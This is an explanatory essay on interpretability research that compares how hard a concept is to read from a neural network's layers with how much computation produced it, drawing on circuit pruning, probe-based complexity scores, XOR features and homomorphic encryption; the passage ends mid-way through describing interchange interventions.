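A standard transformer can't finish early on an easy input, as a program can. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token (a word or piece of a word), by the usual estimate, which Finzi and colleagues adopt. So a model with seven billion parameters does about 14 billion operations to predict the next token, whether that token is "the" or the answer to a hard sum. Attention adds work that grows with the length of the text, but not with its difficulty. The number of layers is also fixed. The cost of computing one concept in such a network therefore has to mean the share of the circuitry, or of the available serial depth, that the concept uses.

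Serial depth constrains what a network can compute. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) tests networks on a problem in which each item in a sequence rearranges five objects and the network must track the combined result. As the number of layers rose from one to eight, transformers could handle longer sequences with over 90% accuracy, in line with the theory. However, some deep models were hard to train and did worse than shallower ones.

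Early measures of the amount of computation in trained networks applied to whole layers. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) starts from circuit complexity but leaves out linear operations, because any sequence of them is equivalent to a single one. It measures the switching of ReLU units between on and off, using the entropy of a layer's on/off pattern across a dataset. The hidden unit in the XOR example switches state for one input in four, which gives 0.81 bits. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) instead merges units that have the same function and counts how many are left in each layer. Neither method measures how much of a layer's computation goes into a particular concept.

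### The smallest sufficient circuit

A more direct method is to delete as much of the network as possible without losing its ability to do one task, then count what is left. In dense networks, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, what is left tends to be large and tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

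They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual input and output channels) that reached a target loss when every other node was frozen at its average activation. The size of the resulting circuit is its number of edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full network badly damaged its performance on the task, so the network depended on them.

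The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's output to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The computation takes only two serial steps, but they are ten layers apart, so within this circuit a probe at the end of the string could not find the type of mark before layer 10. The layer at which a concept becomes readable can therefore be a poor guide to how many steps it took to compute.

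The number of edges also doesn't measure the amount of arithmetic, because a task can have a tiny circuit inside a network that needs a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Circuit size depends on the model as well as the task. Making a model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to break into small circuits. Such models are still small, and Barez and colleagues describe keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open problem.

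A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the pruning method can give misleading node counts. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the replication also included a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

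The count for the real task also depended heavily on the rule for deleting nodes. Setting deleted nodes to zero gave circuits of about 10 nodes, whereas freezing them at their averages gave about 100. Transformers rescale their activations before the output, and in a pruned network this step amplifies the few contributions that remain. When the author held the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. Some nodes also functioned differently in the pruned network than in the full one. In 77 successful pruning runs on another task, many circuits had learned a shortcut that failed on cases the full model usually got right.

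The smallest sufficient circuit shows how little of the network could do the task under particular rules, but the network may use much more. The search can also keep unnecessary nodes, which Gao and colleagues often had to remove by hand. One reply to the LessWrong post recommends deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. A circuit that works only because the effects of the deletions happen to cancel out would then fail the test.

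Later methods search for small circuits in networks already trained in the ordinary way. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with a product of two matrices, AB ≈ W, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, which researchers can delete and test like a neuron. After some retraining, the method worked on every attention and feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 Small at once. It also worked on a single matrix of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B.

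Their control experiment shows how much the count depends on the choice of units. They also factorised the GPT-2 matrix in two ways that reproduce it exactly but have dense factors, and these versions needed more active edges than the sparse version to keep the same behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a network's own feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features. So a special set of units isn't always necessary, but a circuit's size is hard to interpret unless we know which units the researcher counted.

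Substitute networks may also compute their outputs differently from the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that retraining GPT-2 to use sparse attention preserved part of the original circuits but also moved computation into new pathways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, a popular kind of substitute for tracing circuits. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoder could turn a computation with several serial steps into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. A circuit traced this way would understate the serial depth of the original.

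### A score that combines readout and depth

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, avoid searching for circuits. They run linear probes at every layer and ask how early a feature becomes readable. For a feature z and a network with n layers, their score is:

complexity(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ over l of I_V(h_l → z)

V is a family of linear probes. When the feature has a variance of 1, the V-information of these probes equals R², the share of variance they explain, so the score is one minus the average R² across layers. In a network with sixteen blocks, a feature with an R² of 0.9 at every block scores 0.1, while a feature with an R² of 0 at the first twelve blocks and 0.9 at the last four scores 0.775.

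Fel and colleagues applied the score to a ResNet50, the image network that Alain and Bengio had probed. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, so they used dictionary learning, which describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They extracted 10,000 features from the next-to-last layer, about five times its number of neurons, and scored each one on 20,000 images. Features for sky, sea, lines and watermarks scored as simple, and those for ears, whiskers and insect legs as complex.

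Each block of a ResNet adds its output to a copy of its input, which a residual connection carries past the block. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations on both paths, through the block and around it. After about the third block, the copied input carried nearly all the information about the simple features, so later blocks only passed it along. The complex features built up gradually on both paths.

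Complex features also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5. After one pass through the training data, the features with the most influence on the network's output were no simpler than the rest. By the end of training, the most influential features were mostly simpler, although removing many of the complex features together still hurt accuracy.

Average complexity across all features rose early in training and then levelled off, but it fell among the 1% of features with the most influence. Later in training, the features in this top group were readable at earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling, and suggest that the network finds shorter computations for the features it relies on most. But they extracted a new set of 10,000 features at each stage of training, so the decline could also occur if simple features displaced complex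 ones in the top group, without any feature becoming simpler.

The score measures computation only under an assumption, which Fel and colleagues state openly: every layer must present the feature to a linear probe as well as that amount of computation allows. In symbols,

I_V(h_l → z) = I_(V_l)(x → z)

where V_l is the family of decoders that can apply l layers of processing to the input before a linear readout. They consider this reasonable because a network trained to classify images has to make the categories linearly separable by the end. But a network may do better by keeping information in some other form until a later layer needs it. The probes then extract less V-information than the computation so far would allow, and the score overstates the feature's complexity.

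Suppose a network carries two bits unchanged through the first fifteen of its sixteen blocks and then computes their XOR with a single hidden unit. Linear probes can't recover the XOR until after the last block, where they recover it perfectly, so the score is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. A concept that needed all sixteen blocks of serial work would get the same score. Late readability therefore puts no lower limit on the depth a concept requires, because the network may compute the concept later than it has to. Early readability does put an upper limit on that depth, because if a linear probe recovers a feature after block 5, five blocks and a weighted sum are enough to compute it.

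The score also doesn't measure width, so a feature that took a thousand units in the first block would score as low as one that took a single unit. Since every feature comes from the next-to-last layer, the method misses concepts that the network computes in earlier layers and then discards.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption clearly fails early in training, when the network represents some features in a more complicated way than it needs to. The measured complexity of influential features may therefore fall because the network learns to represent them linearly in earlier layers, even if computing them takes as many operations as before.

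### How language models use their depth

Layers may be a poor unit of computational cost, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models do not seem to use more of them on harder problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the depth these models used did not grow with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or the number of steps in a question. Layers in the second half changed the activations much less than those in the first half, and skipping a second-half layer had little effect on the computations in later layers.

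They also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. If so, a concept might appear halfway through both models, after twelve layers in one and twenty-four in the other. An average over layers like Fel's would give the concept the same score in both models, while a count of layers would be twice as high in the deeper one. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, similarly found that Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters use a roughly constant fraction of their layers, and no more for harder tasks.

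In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked the layer at which a model's eventual prediction becomes readable. They used a trained linear map at each layer because applying the model's final output step directly to early layers can be unreliable. Function words and punctuation became readable earlier than nouns and verbs. When a fact took several tokens to state, the first token needed more layers than the rest.

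Early readability may partly reflect guessing, because a model that predicts "the" by default will sometimes be right before it has done much computation on the sentence. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third in the last layer. Later layers overturned almost 80% of those early guesses.

Difficulty is easier to control in a puzzle than in ordinary text. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which required combining between two and ten relationships. The answer was always a single token, so the model had to work it out without writing intermediate steps. In some of the larger models, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains of relationships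 than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The pattern was clearer in models trained further on the task, especially when that training was not designed to preserve general language ability. Models can learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training seems to produce only a limited form of this.

The same experiments bear on Fel's assumption. In all the models, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but in almost all of them these words lost probability in the last few layers. On the ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the end, possibly because the prompts lacked the format used in its training. Curth and colleagues read these answers with the model's own output step, and a trained probe might still have recovered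 them. But if the answers also become harder for a probe to read, a score that averages over all layers will count the decline as extra complexity, even though the model has already computed the answer.

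## Can a concept be easy to read and costly to compute, or the reverse?

Readout complexity and computational cost vary independently. A network can represent the result of a long computation in a form that is simple to read, or represent something that took almost no computation in a form that is very hard to decode. The table gives one example of each combination, judged at a layer near the end of the network.

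| | Cheap to compute | Costly to compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to read** | One input bit that the network carries forward | The parity of many bits, once the network has computed it |
| **Hard to read** | Two primes, once the network has multiplied them and kept only the product | The parity of many bits, computed on encrypted inputs |

The parity of n bits can be much harder to compute than to read. Computing it takes at least n − 1 two-input gates, but once a network has the answer in a single unit, a linear probe can read it with one weighted sum, whatever n is. So there is no upper limit on how much computation a concept can require and still be readable by a linear probe.

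### An easy and a hard feature in the same layer

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built this contrast into a single network. They trained a small network with four hidden layers to report two features of a list of binary inputs:

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The remaining inputs were random noise. The two features were statistically independent and each had its own output, so neither helped the network predict the other. After training, the network got both right on every new example.

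The output layer computes each answer from the last hidden layer with one weighted sum, so perfect accuracy means that both features are linearly readable there. Their costs differ. The network only has to carry A forward, whereas it has to compute the parity. With s = W + X + Y + Z, one way to do so is:

parity = s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3)

Computing the parity takes three hidden units, compared with one for the XOR of two bits. The network also needed many more training steps to learn the parity. Before any training, a linear probe could read A from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights mix the inputs but preserve the information in them. A successful probe for A is therefore not evidence of what the network learned to compute.

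The features did differ in how strongly they affected the activations. Lampinen and colleagues measured this with a regression that runs in the opposite direction from a probe and predicts the activations from the concept:

R² = 1 − E‖h − W·c(x)‖² / E‖h‖²

Here h is measured from its average, and R² is the share of the activation variance that the concept explains. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

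A tenfold gap in variance makes little difference to a linear probe. For a yes-or-no feature that is true half the time, the variance is proportional to the square of the distance between the average activations for "yes" and for "no". The parity's distance is therefore about a third of the easy feature's (1/√10), which a probe can offset with weights about three times as large. The parity would score as somewhat harder to read on a measure of readout complexity that penalises large weights, such as the nuclear norm, but not on accuracy.

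The gap matters more for methods that treat variance as a sign of importance, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two of these directions, the network's output for A was still perfect, but its output for the parity was at chance and improved only with at least four directions. Yet the network used both features. Shifting the activations along the direction for one feature flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input, without changing the other answer unless the shift was extremely large. Smaller shifts were enough to flip the parity answer, as expected from the parity's smaller distance.

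### Can the strength of a feature show its cost?

The feature that was harder to compute explained less of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether this gap came from the difficulty of the features or from the order in which the network learned them. The network normally learns A almost at once, so they trained one on the parity until it had mastered that task, and only then added A. The gap narrowed, but A still explained more of the variance. Variance therefore depends partly on learning order, and can't by itself show how hard a feature is to compute.

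Part of the remaining gap arises because there are several ways to compute a non-linear feature. For example, a network can compute XOR(X, Y) as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The two methods have different intermediate results:

| X | Y | X or Y | X and Y | X without Y | Y without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
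| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read the XOR of X and Y perfectly from either of two pairs of results, by subtracting "X and Y" from "X or Y", or by adding "X without Y" to "Y without X". The first pair has the same values for the inputs 01 and 10, and the second pair has the same values for 00 and 11. Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no decoder can convert one pair into the other. A perfect probe score therefore can't show which pair the network computed.

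A regression on the final parity doesn't capture the variance in such intermediate results, so Lampinen and colleagues repeated it with a separate label for each of the 16 possible patterns of W, X, Y and Z. These labels can capture any function of the four bits. The gap was still large when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the parity first. In some of those cases, the parity's inputs explained slightly more variance than A. So learning order and the variety of possible computations together explain most of the difference.

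The variance a feature explains also depends on things unrelated to how much computation it takes. Of two equally hard features, the one present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than the one present in 50%. In some results, the harder feature was even represented more strongly. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape took them longest to learn. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the parity over A when they were trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a common training algorithm. A feature's strength therefore depends too much on the network's design and training history to be a useful measure of how much computation the feature takes.

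### Two primes and their product

For the opposite case, suppose a network receives two large primes, multiplies them, and keeps only the product in its next layer. The network doesn't have to compute the primes, because they are its input. Each whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the product determines both primes. But a decoder has to factor the product to recover them.

RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public factoring challenge, shows how much more work it takes to factor a number than to multiply its factors. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two prime factors, which have 135 digits each. Multiplying them by the school method takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits, which a computer can do in far less than a second. Weis found the factors in September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*,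 this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years. A probe for the primes would need a similar effort for every new pair, since factoring one product doesn't help factor the next.

The primes are easy to read at the input and hard to read one layer later, so readout complexity can rise or fall through a network. This example requires the network to erase the primes. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a probe could normally still find the primes unless a later step cancelled them out.

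Encryption can also make a concept hard to read with little computation, and the simplest cipher takes a single gate. Let a be a fair random message bit and b an independent, fair random key bit, and suppose the activations hold b and a XOR b. Together they determine a, so their mutual information with a is 1 bit, but their linear V-information about a is 0 bits, as with any XOR of two independent fair coin flips. A probe with one hidden unit could undo this cipher, but stronger ciphers prevent much more powerful decoders from recovering the message.

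The encrypted-message example in Xu and colleagues uses RSA, which relies on products of two primes like the one above. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it quickly takes the private key. A network could hold a message in plain text at one layer, encrypt it at the next, and decrypt it with the private key at a third. If the concept is a yes-or-no property of the message that is true half the time and easy to read in plain text, its mutual information with the activations is 1 bit at all three layers, but its V-information is about 1 bit at the first layer, about 0 at the second, and about 1 at the third.

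Nobody has proved that factoring, or breaking any cipher of this kind, is hard for every fast decoder. V-information depends on the best decoder in V, whether or not anyone has discovered it. If V contains an undiscovered fast factoring program, the primes already have high V-information, and every failed attempt to read them has underestimated it. Failed probes are therefore only provisional evidence that a concept is hard to read, whereas a working decoder proves that it is easy to read.

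For example, in late 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the announcement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The statement doesn't name the affected systems. Two days earlier, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA.

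### Computing on encrypted activations

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use homomorphic encryption as a counterexample to the idea that a network can compute only with readable concepts. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The encrypted numbers remain in use, unlike two primes that a network multiplies and then discards.

A toy version of RSA shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, cube it and take the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. Someone who sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. That is exactly the encrypted form of 6, since 6 cubed is also 216. They have multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number or the answer. (With a number as small as 33 the code is easy to break, so real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long.)

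RSA in this form supports multiplication but not addition, and it always encrypts the same number in the same way. Fully homomorphic schemes support both operations. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) gives the defining properties, where [m] is the encrypted form of m and Dec is decryption:

Dec([m₁] ⊕ [m₂]) = m₁ + m₂ + ε

Dec([m₁] ⊙ [m₂]) = m₁ · m₂ + ε

The symbols ⊕ and ⊙ stand for operations on encrypted numbers, and ε is a small error. Encrypting the same number twice gives two different results that both look random. Errors build up over a long calculation, and for decades nobody knew how to keep them small enough to continue indefinitely. *FHEON* (2025), which describes software for running neural networks on encrypted data, credits the solution to the cryptographer Craig Gentry, who showed in 2009 how to do this by refreshing the encrypted numbers.

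Addition and multiplication are enough to compute any Boolean circuit. The XOR of two bits, for example, is a + b − 2ab. Applying this formula three times to encrypted W, X, Y and Z gives the encrypted parity, and longer lists of bits need proportionally more steps. Someone with the private key could decrypt each intermediate result and find the value an ordinary network would have at that step. Without the key, no known practical decoder can get anything from the activations, so the parity is hard to read as well as computationally intensive.

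Engineers already build neural networks that work this way. *FHEON* describes an arrangement in which a user encrypts data and sends it to a cloud server, the server runs the network on the encrypted data, and the user decrypts the result. The server's operator could record every activation and train any number of probes on them, but would learn nothing about the data as long as the encryption held.

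Gentry's original scheme, like most later ones, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that solves some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the problems are large enough. Aaronson concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that two standard lattice problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is too slow to be practical. CIRG estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards with this algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system that runs on ordinary computers. Since probes run on ordinary computers,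 the counterexample still holds.

### Do networks make features readable for their own later layers?

Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and that this may hint at why networks tend to learn simpler formats. They don't suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. Ordinary transformers are also badly suited to homomorphic encryption because it allows only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate or replace standard components such as softmax (which turns scores into proportions) and the rescaling step.

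A more general reason to expect readable formats is that a network's later layers have to use what its earlier layers produce. Each unit in a feed-forward step applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of the activations, so it is not much more powerful than a linear probe. A later unit can pick up a linearly readable feature with one weighted sum, but if the feature is encrypted, the later layers need a decryption circuit first. Training would also have trouble finding such a circuit, because it improves the weights in small steps, and a nearly correct decryption key usually works no better than a random one.

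An experiment in the 2024 paper suggests that the form of a feature affects what later stages learn to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had already learned the easy and hard features. Both features predicted the new label equally well. When both were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them about equally, but when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Linear and non-linear classifiers gave similar results. But both features were linearly readable throughout, so the experiment shows an effect of strength, not a preference for linear formats over non-linear ones.

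Different networks often develop similar representations, and some of these also resemble representations in brains. This could mean that learning systems in general face pressure towards formats that are efficient to compute with. The 2025 paper considers this possibility, but also suggests that the similarity may come mainly from the simplest features, which dominate the variance in every system whether or not they are the most important.

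I think the argument from later layers makes homomorphic encryption a poor model of what ordinary training produces.

The argument gives good reason to believe that if a later layer uses a concept, a fairly small decoder could read the concept at that layer. The decoder might have to be nonlinear, since a later layer can undo an XOR with one hidden unit. The argument doesn't cover concepts the network no longer needs, such as the two primes after it has multiplied them.

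How easily a concept can be read is weaker evidence of how much computation produced it when training pushes features towards readable formats. If training puts every feature that later layers need into the same convenient form, a copied input bit and the result of a long parity calculation will both be linearly readable, as they were in the 2024 experiment. We then can't tell from readout complexity at that layer which one took more computation.

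Comparing layers gives somewhat better evidence, but only if networks make concepts readable as soon as they have computed them, which Fel and colleagues assume in their complexity score. Even then, the comparison shows roughly where the network finished computing a concept, but not how many units it used.

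## When does a successful probe mislead?

If a linear probe reads a concept accurately, the concept has low readout complexity at that layer, at least on inputs like those in the test. Researchers often also conclude that training taught the network the concept, that the network computes it for a purpose, or that the network's output depends on it. Any of these can be false even when the probe is always right. If the probe is more powerful than a linear one, the concept may not even have low readout complexity, because the probe may be doing the computation itself.

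### Concepts readable from an untrained network

In the two-bit example, one well-chosen hidden unit was enough to make the XOR linearly readable. A handful of hidden units with random weights would usually work too, because the probe only needs some weighted sum of them to match the XOR. Kutluozen and colleagues apply this point to networks in general, using a 2007 result about random features. If an untrained layer with random weights is wide enough, a linear probe on it can recover almost any concept that varies smoothly enough with the input, to within any chosen error tolerance and with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The result doesn't say how wide the layer must be.

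Kutluozen and colleagues studied this question in a simulation. Each input was a point in a square, and the concepts were its two coordinates. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled the coordinates, and a small ReLU network processed the result. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the coordinates. Once the networks had about 100 hidden units, linear probes did as well on the random networks as on the trained ones.

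The two kinds of network differed on reverse predictivity, the share of activation variance that the concepts explain, which Lampinen and colleagues also measured. With 1,024 hidden units, the results were:

| Network | R² of the probe | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

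Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Reading a coordinate from a direction in which the activations vary little requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the activations to vary mainly with the coordinates. Without the penalty, the network's coordinate outputs were just as accurate, but its activations kept more unrelated variation.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose two further checks. Spectral concentration measures the extent to which the directions of greatest variance are linear functions of the concepts. Transfer means training a probe under one condition and testing it under another. In the simulation, the widest random networks did nearly as well on transfer as the trained ones, so transfer alone can't show that a network has learned a concept.

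They then applied the checks to pretrained vision models, using drawings of four people and two animals. Each scene could appear in either of two visual styles, and the probes had to recover the twelve coordinates that give the figures' positions. For DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels, the probes reached an average R² of 0.88. A copy with random weights got 0.33 with a probe penalty setting that put it at a disadvantage, and 0.66 with a better setting, so a good part of the probe's success didn't depend on training. Training mattered most for the animals, which are small in the pictures.

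The ratio between the two models was larger for reverse R², which was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. Neither could have reached 1, because twelve coordinates can explain at most the variance along the twelve leading directions. In one of the two styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of this maximum and the random one 5%. When the probes were applied to the other visual style, their average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. These correlations come from a different summary of the image than the R² figures. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure related to the positions, but that the positions are far from dominating the representation.

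A network can learn a concept and still have low reverse predictivity for it. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the network learned to compute and use the parity, which explained only around 5% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based checks undervalue such features. Among the versions of DINOv3, the largest gave the best probe results and the lowest reverse R², perhaps because larger models represent more things besides the positions. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is a more direct way to answer the narrower question of whether training made a concept readable.

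A successful probe on a random layer correctly measures readout complexity, because one weighted sum recovers the concept. But its success isn't evidence about computational cost, because a random layer performs the same operations whichever concept the researcher later probes for, and none of those operations is there to produce that concept.

### XORs with no evident use

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, a and b, it may well linearly represent their XOR too, even if it has no obvious use for it. In January 2024 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks tried to disprove this. Representing a and b linearly does not guarantee that their XOR is also linearly represented, because a linear rule that uses only a and b gets at most 75% of cases right, as the two-bit example showed.

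Marks gave the model LLaMA-2-13B statements that placed a city in a country, half of them containing the word "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. One probe had to detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true when a statement has one of the two words but not both. This feature has no obvious use to a language model, but the probe detected it almost perfectly. So did probes for the XORs of other arbitrary pairs, such as whether a random text ended in "true" or "false" and then in "banana" or "shed". Marks concluded that Shah had been right. The result may not hold everywhere, since an early attempt to repeat it with another model, using the sentiment of Amazon reviews as one of the features, reached only 75% accuracy.

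Shah's explanation was that XORs are useful as general-purpose ingredients. If a model has a, b and a XOR b in separate directions, a later layer can obtain any Boolean function of a and b with one weighted sum. For example:

a AND b = (a + b − (a XOR b)) / 2

A model can't do this for every combination of features, because N of them form about N²/2 pairs but 2^N subsets. Shah expected XORs of many features to be weaker or absent.

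The XORs could also arise by accident. Marks tested the simplest version of this idea by shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistics. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. The XOR therefore depends on something the model learned, though it could still be a by-product. A model computes many features that each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b, and a probe can add up these weak signals. Or the model's computation of a may change slightly when b is present, for instance because the two share neurons. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, a probe can pick up a small but consistent difference.

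Later work on toy models makes the accidental explanation more plausible. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) showed that one layer can make the ANDs of all pairs of m features linearly readable, as long as few features are active at once. This takes roughly m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, which is far fewer than the number of pairs. The XORs are then linearly readable too, because a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

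Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on this problem to see which solution it would learn. It had 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and 1,000 neurons from which a linear readout had to recover all 4,950 ANDs. Each neuron ended up with roughly one of two weights for every input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs v1 and v2, the neurons therefore fall into four groups:

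- Neurons in group A have the positive weight for both inputs.
- Those in B1 have the positive weight for v1 and the negative weight for v2.
- Those in B2 have the negative weight for v1 and the positive weight for v2.
- Those in C have the negative weight for both.

With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

| v1 | v2 | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
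|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Newgas trained the network to provide the AND in the second-to-last column, but not the XOR in the last. The other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of readouts. Newgas suggests that any Boolean circuit may be linearly readable, with some error, from sparse features that a layer stores in sufficiently random directions. The error grows quickly with the number of features involved. In the shuffled LLaMA model, however, random weights did not produce a readable XOR, and a toy model with clean, separate inputs can't explain why.

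Unwanted XORs can make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a using only inputs where b is false. On those inputs a and a XOR b are identical, but where b is true they are opposites. Let the activations vary by ±1 along the direction for a and by ±r along the direction for the XOR, and let the probe point from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one. When a is true, its score is then

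1 + r² if b is false, and 1 − r² if b is true.

If the XOR is as strong as a, the score is zero whenever b is true, and the probe is useless there. If the XOR is a third as strong, the score only drops from 1.11 to 0.89. Probes often generalise, which suggests that XORs are usually weaker. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. Another reason probes generalise is that an XOR can take larger weights to read. In Newgas's network, reading v1 from the four groups takes weights of at most 4, but reading the XOR takes one as large as 13.3, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will usually rely on v1.

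The XOR probes also measure readout complexity correctly, but they can't show that the network has a circuit for computing the XOR. If the XOR is a by-product of other computations, the network may have needed no extra computation to produce it. The number of readable features in a layer also doesn't show how much the network computes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of Boolean features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, whereas the number a fixed-depth network can compute grows no faster than about the square of the width, under certain assumptions about the task and the weights.

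### Decoders that do the computation

A non-linear probe may do the computation itself. Control tasks can detect a probe that memorises labels. Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by intervening on the network instead of only reading from it, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem arises with interventions.

The method they examine is the interchange intervention. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using, and tests whether changing one of the algorithm's variables inside the network has the effect the algorithm predicts. One of their tasks uses sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and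 it outputs the other person's name. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on this sentence, where the giver is the person named second.
2. Run it on another sentence, where the giver is the person named first.
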